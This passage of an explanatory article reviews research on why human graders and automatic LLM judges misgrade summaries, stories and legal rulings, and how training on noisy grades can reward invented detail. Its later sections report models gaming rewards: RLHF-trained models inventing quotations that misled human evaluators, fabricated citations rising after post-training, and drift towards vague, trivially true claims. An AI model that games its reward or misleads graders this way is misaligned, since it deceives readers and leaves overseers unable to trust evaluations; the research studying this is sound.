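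Each reader received $200 to check five models' summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. The total for 130 summaries and 3,158 claims was $5,200, or $40 a summary and $1.65 a claim. This total doesn't cover the time spent reading the novels. Each book had only one paid reader, so apparently only one person labeled most of the claims.

Half of the unfaithful claims that the team analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. Claims about events that never happen are especially hard to check. One summary said that a character called Patricia confronts June for selling her daughter's manuscript. Patricia never does, but no single passage establishes that, so the reader has to know the whole book to catch the error.

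Subjective judgment was the problem in only 7% of the unfaithful claims. In one such claim, a character confronted his past actions, but the reader didn't think he made any real effort to. The 7% figure probably understates how much is open to dispute, because readers also marked 7% to 17% of claims, depending on the model, as partly supported. Kim and colleagues left those claims out of their tests of automatic judges because the labels were too subjective.

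The models that wrote the summaries are now well out of date, but a person still takes just as long to read a novel. Faster checking may find far fewer errors, as it did when two novelists rushed through the ConStory-Bench stories.

Even a summary can be too long for a single verdict to be informative. DiverSumm includes government-report summaries that average 15 sentences. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 25 DiverSumm summaries sentence by sentence and found that 72% contained both supported and unsupported sentences.

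### Experts and well-written errors

Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on two datasets in which humans had labelled individual sentences, and split each sentence into about five smaller claims. One dataset, TofuEval, has 4,903 sentences labelled by experts. The mean of the claim scores again beat the minimum for every model on both datasets.

All five models objected to at least one small claim in 13.9% of the sentences that TofuEval's experts had approved. The researchers reviewed ten of those sentences and found real errors in four. If that tiny sample is representative, about one in 18 of the sentences that experts approved contains an error.

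One of the four errors was a wrong digit in the number of a council resolution. Another was the claim that a city will provide 10.4 acres for housing, when the source contains only a recommendation to approve the plan. The experts may have overlooked these errors or thought them too minor to count.

Expert knowledge helps graders check some claims, such as the one about Nicklaus's Masters wins, and a lawyer may notice that a summary changes the meaning of a ruling. But noticing a wrong digit mostly takes time and attention. Existing studies don't show how much expertise helps, because the texts, instructions and pay differ as well as the graders. A fair comparison would keep those the same for experts and crowd workers.

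Graders may be more likely to miss or excuse an error in a longer summary. If they average accuracy across sentences, one false sentence counts for half the score of a two-sentence summary but only a tenth of the score of a ten-sentence one. If they penalize any error but check carelessly, a longer summary gives them more chances to lose concentration and miss one.

Confident wording may also make errors harder to notice. In another of the four TofuEval errors, the source describes one more attempt to restore weapons inspections before any American military action, but the summary states that the United States might act regardless of how the meetings go. Dropping a condition makes a sentence simpler and firmer, which may make it more convincing, but this example can't establish that the tone misled the graders. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a hedged sentence and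 a confident one, then comparing how often people catch it.

Fluent summaries may also discourage people from opening the source. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research that found people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click the links that followed. This finding may apply less to paid graders, who, unlike shoppers, are responsible for checking the summary.

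### When a summary changes what a grader remembers

Graders who don't reopen the source rely on memory, which the summary itself can affect. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an AI-generated summary of it. People who read a misleading summary were significantly less accurate about the video than those who read an accurate one.

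According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post about the study, participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a car approaches either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. The misleading summaries named the wrong sign.

The analysis covered 328 people. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the misleading summary led people towards the wrong answer. Participants still remembered other things well. For example, 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or night.

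The researchers deliberately edited the AI-generated text to name the wrong road sign, a detail that is easy to forget. The group that read the accurate version had just seen the right answer, so the 83.6% figure doesn't measure unaided memory. Some people may have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the summary more. This hardly matters for grading, because the grader gives the summary's wrong answer either way.

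*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, found a weaker effect. After 180 people had read an article, some read an honest or misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The misleading summary produced only slightly more than the honest conditions, and the difference could have been chance. With about 36 people in each of its five conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

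Still, an error in a summary could change what graders remember of the source. Suppose someone reads the Harwick item on Monday and a summary with "six months" on Tuesday. If that person then remembers "six months" as part of the item, the error will seem to match the source. Other graders read the same error and may misremember the item in the same way, so they would agree more often while becoming less accurate.

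Graders can guard against mistakes by finding the relevant passage before they choose a label. FABLES partly followed this method. Its readers had the full text of the novel and quoted evidence where they could. But one reader reported knowing right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, and then struggling to find a quotation for it. For 107 claims, readers found no evidence either way.

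Graders who only look for sentences the source doesn't support also miss what a summary leaves out. Before the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the clips. According to SmarterArticles, 19 of them didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreement between graders is worth recording. If half of all careful readers think the Harwick item implies water damage, then labeling it only "supported" or "unsupported" discards the graders' most useful finding, which is that readers are evenly split.

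Datasets also differ in how split votes are settled. AggreFact-CNN combines summaries from several older datasets, including FRANK and SummEval. A summary from FRANK counts as faithful if most annotators found no factual error, while one from SummEval counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it the top score for consistency. A summary that satisfies only two of three annotators is therefore faithful under FRANK's rule but unfaithful under SummEval's.

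The alternative to a majority vote is to store the distribution of votes. Suppose ten graders all accept the sentence about the library's closure, and six accept the one about water damage. A majority vote labels both sentences "supported". Storing the share of graders who accepted each sentence, 1.0 and 0.6, preserves the difference.

This can change which automatic judge looks better. Suppose one judge gives the water-damage claim a 95% chance of being supported, and another gives it 60%. A common way to score such a forecast, q, is its squared distance from the label, where lower is better. Against the majority label of 1, the confident judge scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and the cautious judge scores 0.16. Averaged over all ten votes, the score is

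0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

which gives 0.36 for the confident judge and 0.24 for the cautious one. The majority label rewards the judge that ignores the disagreement, while the full set of votes rewards the judge that predicts it.

Collecting a distribution of judgments costs more because it requires more graders. At FABLES's rates, ten readers would cost $400 per summary. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of how readers in general would judge a claim. If readers are evenly split, about a third of ten-person panels will divide 7–3 or more unevenly.

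A more serious objection is that a distribution of votes can make carelessness look like a difference of opinion. If six of ten graders miss the "six months" error, that claim gets 0.6, the same score as the water damage claim, although it is plainly wrong. Graders should therefore see the relevant passage and be able to change their votes before they are stored. A separate severity score would keep the dispute about "city hall" from looking like doubt about what the source contains.

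Someone still has to decide whether to print a sentence when graders disagree about it. If each grader's vote is recorded, readers can choose a cut-off that suits how cautious they are, such as keeping only claims that at least 95% of graders accept.

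## Why automatic judges misgrade summaries and stories

Automatic judges are cheaper than human graders and come in two main designs. A claim checker tests each claim in an output against the source. A scoring judge has a list of criteria in its prompt and either grades one whole output or picks the better of two.

### Checking one claim at a time

A claim checker splits the output into claims, looks for support for each in the source, and combines the results into a score, such as the share of claims the source supports. Any of these steps can go wrong. If the checker separates "They should take six weeks" from the sentence before it, it may lose the information that "they" refers to the repairs. It can also overlook errors, as GPT-5 did with more than a quarter of those in VeriGray. And a score that adds up separate claims misses errors that appear only when claims are read together, such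 as the dragon that chases a prince while asleep.

A checker can also ignore who is making a claim. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this produced a false finding in Rodrigues's earlier work. Three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an adviser) planned a trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and told it to repeat its details in every update. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent saw everything the others wrote. GPT-4o mini then compared each output with six facts about the trip and listed every fact that any statement in the output contradicted.

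The judge flagged 29% of the facts when the agents exchanged no messages and 55% when they shared everything. Rodrigues took this to mean that the false destination was spreading through the team. But many of the flagged sentences pointed out the mistake. A planner has caught the error if it writes that the booking record has Lisbon and the task has Barcelona, yet the judge counted that sentence as a hallucination.

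Rodrigues then had three newer judges, each from a different company, relabel the saved outputs. The judges separated wrong values that an output stated as true from wrong values it attributed to another agent or record.

| Share of facts | No messages | Everything shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value only attributed | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
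| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| Flagged by the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |

The planner and adviser wrote 50 of the graded outputs when everything was shared. The new judges found, by majority vote, that 49 of these outputs attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it as true.

These two agents wrote five of every eight graded outputs, and the false destination affected two of the six facts, the city and its airport. If all their outputs had merely reported both wrong values, the combined rate would have risen by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 percentage points. Their reports actually added 20.4 points, so the rate rose almost as far as it could on those two facts, even though neither agent adopted the error. Grading more outputs wouldn't have helped, because sharing messages itself produces more reports for the judge to misread.

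The corrected result also has weaknesses, since no person has yet checked the new labels and only ten trials had full sharing. In 40 new trials per condition, with two Claude models as judges, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points when both judges had to agree on a label and raised it by 1.6 points when one was enough. So sharing may spread some errors, but far fewer than the original result of 26.5 points suggested.

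Summaries and stories contain many reported claims. Suppose the Harwick item also mentioned that a resident had told a radio station the books were ruined, and that the council denied it. A summary could correctly include "One resident claimed the books were ruined", but a checker that compares this with the fact that the books are safe would flag it. If the summary dropped "One resident claimed", it would be wrong, but a checker that looks for similar wording in the source might pass it. Characters in fiction also lie, which is why Halvor's bluff about his cat looked like a plot hole. Labelling each claim as asserted or attributed would help, and in Rodrigues's set-up it required no extra calls to the judge.

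### Giving one mark to a whole text

A scoring judge receives instructions, criteria, the text and sometimes the source or a reference answer. It isn't required to check any particular claim before giving a score, so a text can score well by resembling good work.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example of an automatic judge misgrading written work. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a ruling on a set of facts. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the models' rulings. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

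| Ruling written by | Total out of 100: examiners, GPT-4o | Use of the law, out of 30: examiners, GPT-4o | Style and language, out of 10: examiners, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37, 88 | 0, 28 | 7, 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30, 90 | 0, 28 | 7, 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8, 85 | 0, 28 | 3, 8 |

GPT-4o's marks for style were within a point of the examiners' for two of the three rulings, but on the law it gave 28 out of 30 to rulings that the examiners gave zero. The models that wrote the rulings had cited provisions that don't exist and misapplied real ones, and GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem. GPT-4o's marks were high enough to pass all three rulings, as the pass mark was 50. It also put the ruling by Bielik, a small Polish model, five points behind the best one, while the examiners put it 29 points behind.

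The examiners also thought at first glance that the rulings looked real, but changed their minds after reading them closely. GPT-4o had the correct analysis to compare with but apparently made little use of it, and its written feedback was mostly superficial. This evidence comes from one exam with three scripts, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Scoring judges also seem to struggle with criteria that depend on the source text. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion. They then averaged the gap between the actual and predicted ratings for each summary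 on each criterion. A large gap means the judges rated that summary erratically on that criterion.

Cong and colleagues called an item hard if its distance was above the median for the group. For consistency, 75% of items were hard for the models and 51% for the human raters. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The models' ratings varied most on consistency, the criterion that most requires checking the article. This could happen because some judges notice an error and others don't, but it could also happen if the judges were merely guessing.

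### Marks for creativity

A judge scoring a story usually has no source or reference answer to check it against. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested one such judge, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, on 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers and Llama both rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told which stories came from models. Llama rated each quality in a separate request so that one rating wouldn't influence the next.

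| Average rating | People, human stories | People, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Llama gave every model-written story full marks on six of the qualities, including creativity and originality, so those marks don't help anyone choose between the five models.

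Llama's marks for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with people's. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the stories in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between Llama's ratings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Llama seems to have rated creativity by different criteria. People gave high creativity ratings to stories they also found novel, original and surprising. Llama's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration and were unrelated to its ratings for surprise.

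However, the human ratings are a weak standard. Each story had only about 2.2 readers on average. Most of the volunteers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Many may therefore have judged human stories in a model's wording, which could have hidden differences visible in the English. Llama was also at a disadvantage, because one of the qualities it rated was whether the story fitted the request, but the published prompt has a slot only for the story.

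In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too harsh a judge of story plots. They collected 150 plots written by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 written by models, which they labelled uncreative. Claude scored each plot from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and they counted a plot as creative if it got at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people, so precision was perfect but recall was 0.02 (3 of the 150 human plots).

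That figure reflects the cut-off more than the judge's ability to compare plots. Claude gave the human plots 2.69 on average and the model plots 2.02. Given the spreads Lu and colleagues report, and assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen model plot about three times in four. People who compared pairs from the study's three datasets agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so Claude may have ranked plots about as well as people do, even though it almost never gave one a high mark.

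The labels are also crude, because this scheme would count a judge as wrong for correctly rating a person's plot as dull or a model's plot as original.

Lu and colleagues' other low figure, a correlation of 0.159, concerns research papers. A judge scored each paper's contribution from its introduction, and its scores barely tracked those of the conference's reviewers. The best model Lu and colleagues tried reached 0.234. The reviewers had presumably read more than the introduction, which may explain some of the disagreement.

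Some of the judges' errors can be detected without human labels, because the judges contradict themselves. On a third dataset, of practical problems and solutions, Lu and colleagues first asked whether a solution was conventional, then asked whether it was unconventional. About 20% of the second verdicts contradicted the first. When a judge evaluated the same item three times, it gave consistent answers in only 40% of cases.

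### Whether judges favour text written by models

Researchers have known for some time that models tend to overrate their own writing. Tutone and colleagues' result suggests a broader preference, since Llama wrote none of the stories it rated so highly. The most extreme example comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 105 researchers compared drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the published work on a topic. The researchers judged drafts on topics they knew, without seeing who or what had written them. They chose the better draft on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness.

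Zhao and colleagues turned about 3,000 of these judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With a 400-point lead, the higher-rated side is favoured ten to one. They then had Qwen3-235B, an open model, judge a sample of 500 comparisons with a simple prompt.

| Overall usefulness | Experts' rating | Qwen's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
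| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first of ten, and Qwen ranked them eighth. Qwen almost never chose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2. Taken literally, its ratings imply that the human draft would win about once in 280,000 comparisons.

Qwen's ranking agreed most with the experts' on coverage, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 on the other criteria. Zhao and colleagues suggest that coverage is easier to judge because it is close to checking whether the expected papers are included. But Qwen still underrated the human drafts on coverage, again ranking them eighth.

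The human drafts account for most of the disagreement. Without them, the published ratings put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order for overall usefulness, with a correlation of 0.97. Including them lowers the correlation to 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report 0.47, perhaps because they used a different subset of comparisons. Qwen could evidently tell a strong AI system from a weak one. Zhao and colleagues think it mistook the fluency typical of models for quality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by having a model polish the human drafts without changing their content.

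Other studies show no such bias. Claude rated human plots higher in Lu and colleagues' test. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges saw a source document with one human summary and five by models, and the researchers excluded the scores that models gave their own summaries. Across five datasets, the human summaries scored 0.29 to 0.51 points above the models' average on two measures. On the other two, the difference was at most 0.12 points in either direction. Seeing the source may explain why these judges showed no such bias, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

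### Where judges do match people

Several studies have found automatic judges that agree well with people. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), ten model set-ups turned German court rulings into press releases. An automatic judge's ranking of the ten had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. *BriefMe* (2025) asked legal experts to score the ratings given by an automatic judge and by human assessors. For summaries of legal arguments, the automatic judge's ratings earned an average of 4.6 out of 5, while those of human assessors earned between 2.4 and 4.2. Both studies were small, and the judge in *BriefMe* also wrote a justification for each rating, which may have led the experts to score it higher. Even so, the results suggest that automatic judges can assess at least some legal writing.

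One difference is whether a study tests a judge on single texts or on averages. Suppose a judge picks the better of two texts 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Over 100 comparisons between two systems, it has about a 97% chance of picking the better system more often than the other. Qwen's results fit this pattern. It matched the experts on only 55% to 62% of single comparisons but ranked the nine AI systems almost as they did.

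Averaging makes the effect of a bias worse, though. If the judge picks the human draft only 40% of the time when that draft is better, then after 100 comparisons it will almost certainly favour the wrong side. A high correlation across systems is therefore reassuring only if the judge's biases affect all of them about equally. That is more likely when every text comes from a model, as in *CourtPressGER*, than when some come from people. Even then, a high correlation doesn't mean the judge can reliably tell whether a particular summary is accurate.

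A reference can also help a judge. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) cites research on LiteraryQA, a set of questions about literary works, in which even small open models, when given reference answers, ranked systems much as people did. It also cites a creativity test that compares stories with reference texts and picks the better of two up to 75% of the time. The paper's own three judge models had no references when they rated stories from 1 to 10 on 14 aspects of creative writing, and one gave a 10 in 93% of cases.

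But GPT-4o had a reference in the Polish exam and still missed the faults. The difference may come from how much text the model has to compare. An answer to a question about a novel is usually short, so the model can hardly avoid comparing it with the reference, whereas a ruling runs to pages and the model has to decide which passages to compare. Prompting GPT-4o to look up each cited provision would make the task more like claim checking, and might have helped it catch the articles that don't exist.

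Zhao and colleagues brought automatic judges closer to the experts' verdicts by giving them examples. With each new comparison, the judge saw several earlier ones on similar topics or with similar structure, the experts' verdicts on them, and some research gaps that human authors had identified. This raised Qwen's correlation with the experts on overall usefulness from 0.47 to 0.79, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.63. Stronger models started higher and gained less, with GPT-5.4 going from 0.77 to 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.81 to 0.98.

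Still, the judge may have learned less from the examples than these figures suggest. The human drafts cause most of the disagreement in the published ratings, so a judge could improve a lot just by learning that experts prefer drafts that read as if a person wrote them. To rule this out, the researchers would need to include poor human drafts and check whether the judge marked them down.

### Why agreement with people is a weak test

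How well a judge agrees with people depends partly on who does the labelling. Cong and colleagues compared their larger judges with all eight human raters, three experts and five crowd workers, and found a rank correlation of 0.41 for summary quality. Against the three experts alone, the same judges reached 0.69. A developer who saw only the first figure might well have discarded these judges, even though they agreed much more closely with the experts.

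Unreliable labels also limit how high even a perfect judge can score. Suppose two readers' ratings of the same stories have a correlation of 0.2. The average of two such readers' ratings would have a correlation of 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33, with the average of another two. A judge that perfectly predicted the average rating across all readers would have a correlation of about 0.58, the square root of 0.33, with a two-reader average. Tutone and colleagues averaged roughly two readers per story, so Llama's 0.23 for creativity may understate how well it judges, though noise in the human ratings is a less convincing explanation for the correlation of 0.01.

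Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed with each other on 86% of comparisons for overall usefulness, but on only 56% for support for claims and for research suggestions. Qwen's verdicts matched the experts' about as often as the experts matched each other on support for claims (55%), and more often on research suggestions (62%), though the rules for counting ties may differ. But the experts disagreed too often about research suggestions for their verdicts to show whether Qwen is an expert judge of them.

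Agreement among model judges is even weaker evidence. Qwen and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other on 74% to 78% of comparisons on every criterion, including those on which they agreed little with the experts. If the models on a panel all favor polished writing, a clear majority can choose the wrong draft.

Testing judges with planted errors avoids some of this, especially if the summary with the error is better written. A researcher could write a smooth summary of the Harwick item that gives the repair time as six months and a clumsy one that correctly gives it as six weeks, then ask the judge which is more faithful. A judge that picks the smooth one is wrong, even if a panel of readers would have picked it too.

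However, such a test covers only the kind of error planted. Rodrigues compared teams given false details with teams that weren't. The rate of asserted errors rose from 0.5% to 12.5%, so the judges could detect some of them. But 97% of that rise came from the booking agent, which was told to state the false details outright. The judges might still miss an adviser that quietly adopts the wrong city.

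## How training on unreliable grades can reward unsupported detail

When a judge misses an error during training, the model is rewarded for the error and becomes more likely to repeat it, whereas a missed error in a test only makes one score slightly wrong. Human graders who miss errors have the same effect when developers train a reward model on their choices. The size of the problem depends on how often graders miss errors, how often they object to correct content, and how much an objection lowers the reward.

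### When an extra detail pays

Suppose a model could add one more detail to its summary of the Harwick item. The source supports the detail with probability p. The model gains g points if the grader lets the detail pass and loses L if the grader penalises it. Leaving it out scores zero. The grader penalises unsupported details with probability d and supported ones with probability f. Adding the detail pays on average when the chance of a penalty is low enough:

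pf + (1 − p)d < g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 3, the right-hand side is 0.25. If the grader is perfect, the threshold is then 75%, the same as for factual questions with a penalty of 3. Worse graders lead to very different thresholds.

| Unsupported details penalised (d) | Supported details penalised (f) | Adding a detail pays when |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | p is above 0.75 |
| 40% | 10% | p is above 0.5 |
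| 25% | 10% | p is above 0 |
| 20% | 20% | always |
| 40% | 30% | never |

With d at 25% and f at 10%, adding a detail raises the expected reward even if the detail has only a 1% chance of being supported. When d equals f, whether a detail is true no longer affects the reward, and the model does best by adding every detail or none, depending on the penalty. The last row shows that bad grading can also teach a model to leave out true details.

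A larger penalty L can make up for missed errors as long as the grader flags unsupported details at a higher rate (d) than supported ones (f). With d at 40% and f at 10%, raising L from 3 to about 4.7 restores the 75% threshold. But at these rates, if L is 9 or more, false alarms prevent even a detail the model is certain of from raising its expected score. If d equals f, no penalty restores the threshold.

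This illustrative model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the language model can estimate p, that the grader scores each detail separately, and that d and f are the same for every detail. In practice, a language model might learn to add whatever graders rarely check. The formula also assumes no penalty for leaving a detail out. If the grader took off one point for an omission, the threshold for adding the detail would drop from 75% to 50%, even with a perfect grader.

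### Garbled details and invented ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about noisy graders. In their theory, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The outcome depends on how much more often the grader rewards right answers than wrong ones, which equals d − f. If this difference is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the grader's mistakes only slow the process. If it is zero, training favors neither kind of answer, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When the researchers added artificial grading errors while training a small model on Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

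This seems to conflict with the third row of the table, where d is greater than f but adding details always raises the average score. The results differ because Rad and colleagues' model has no option to leave an answer out, so training compares wrong answers only with right ones. In the library summary, that means comparing "six months" with "six weeks". With d at 25% and f at 10%, the right version scores 0.6 points on average and the wrong one scores zero, so training should favour the right one. The invented £200,000 has no right version in the item, so the alternative is to leave it out, which also scores zero. Even a small chance that the item supports the figure therefore makes including it score higher on average. Noisy grading should therefore be better at correcting garbled details than at removing invented ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

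Real graders also make mistakes in patterns, which constant values of d and f don't capture. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built specific error patterns into a grader for a simple task. Depending on the pattern, training slowed, stalled or collapsed, and the grader's overall error rate didn't reliably predict which. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that, as the theory predicts, training with weak software tests didn't make wrong programs more common. Still, close to half of the reward those tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs.

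### An experiment with a missing story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Its rewards came from two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments on this task. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

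People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program. The training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but people approved more answers from after training than from before.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
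|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is 1 − d, so d fell from 53% to 30% with the general reward. If f were 10% and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold for adding a detail would fall from about 65% to 24%. Training can therefore make graders less reliable, which increases the average reward for unsupported details.

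The trained reading model often made up evidence. In one case it invented quotations with figures on the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The untrained model also made up evidence, but often clumsily. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actually being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

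However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. In a rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

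Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They fixed only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that people short of time can't check a long passage either.

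The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is more useful as an example of what happens when a grader can't see the source. A reward model without the story can score an argument only on how it sounds, so d and f should be close. The same should be true when a person grades a summary without reading the document.

### One model trained with different rewards

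In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards by training the same open model, Qwen3-8B, with each and testing it on biographies and other long factual answers. One reward was a judge's score for overall quality. Another, VeriScore, was the share of an answer's claims that were supported by retrieved web pages. Their own reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise.

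| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Score on AlpacaEval, a general chat test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training for overall quality slightly increased hallucination, both in this model and in a smaller version. The reason may be that the quality judge's scores depended little on factual accuracy. In one example, when the researchers corrected a factual error in an answer, the judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so L in the formula was tiny.

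The reward for avoiding contradictions had the opposite effect. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

Models could exploit the factual rewards too. Those trained on the share of supported claims drifted towards vague statements that were trivially true. The reward for avoiding contradictions led to very short, uninformative answers when the researchers let the model move too far from its original behaviour. Because that reward penalises only contradictions, it would not penalise an invented £200,000 if no retrieved page mentioned the budget. The results may not carry over exactly to summaries, because other models did all the fact-checking and the trained model answered from memory.

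*MedAgent-R1* (2026) is closer to summarisation because its medical answers are supposed to be based on retrieved evidence. Training that didn't reward faithfulness improved correctness but lowered the rating for factual support from 3.25 to 2.82. A combined quality score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the drop in factual support. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support to 4.55 and hardly changed correctness.

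### Fake citations in released models

These experiments show what particular rewards can do, but not whether rewards had the same effect on the models people use. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this effect in open models at different stages of training. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for quality while actual quality gets worse. Across 900 questions on law, science and medicine, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after.

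Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, but not in most of the base models. Asking for equally long answers had less effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations and gave it no information about which citations existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

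This fits the theory that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward could settle the question.

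### Rubrics that reward inclusion

A model can earn a single score for a whole text in many ways. Developers increasingly replace that score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one at a time. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that the text meets. Developers also use checklists, a simpler version of rubrics that they often extract from the user's instructions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that checklists substantially improve how reliably models follow instructions.

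But a rubric can itself reward hallucination. Here is an invented one for the Harwick summary:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the day the library closed | 3 |
| Gives the cause | 2 |
| Gives the new location of the books | 2 |
| Gives the cost of repairs | 2 |
| Contains nothing that the item doesn't support | 1 |

The item doesn't mention a cost, so a complete, faithful summary scores 8 out of 10. A summary that adds an invented cost of £200,000 scores 9, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

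Real rubrics can be just as lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analysed rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

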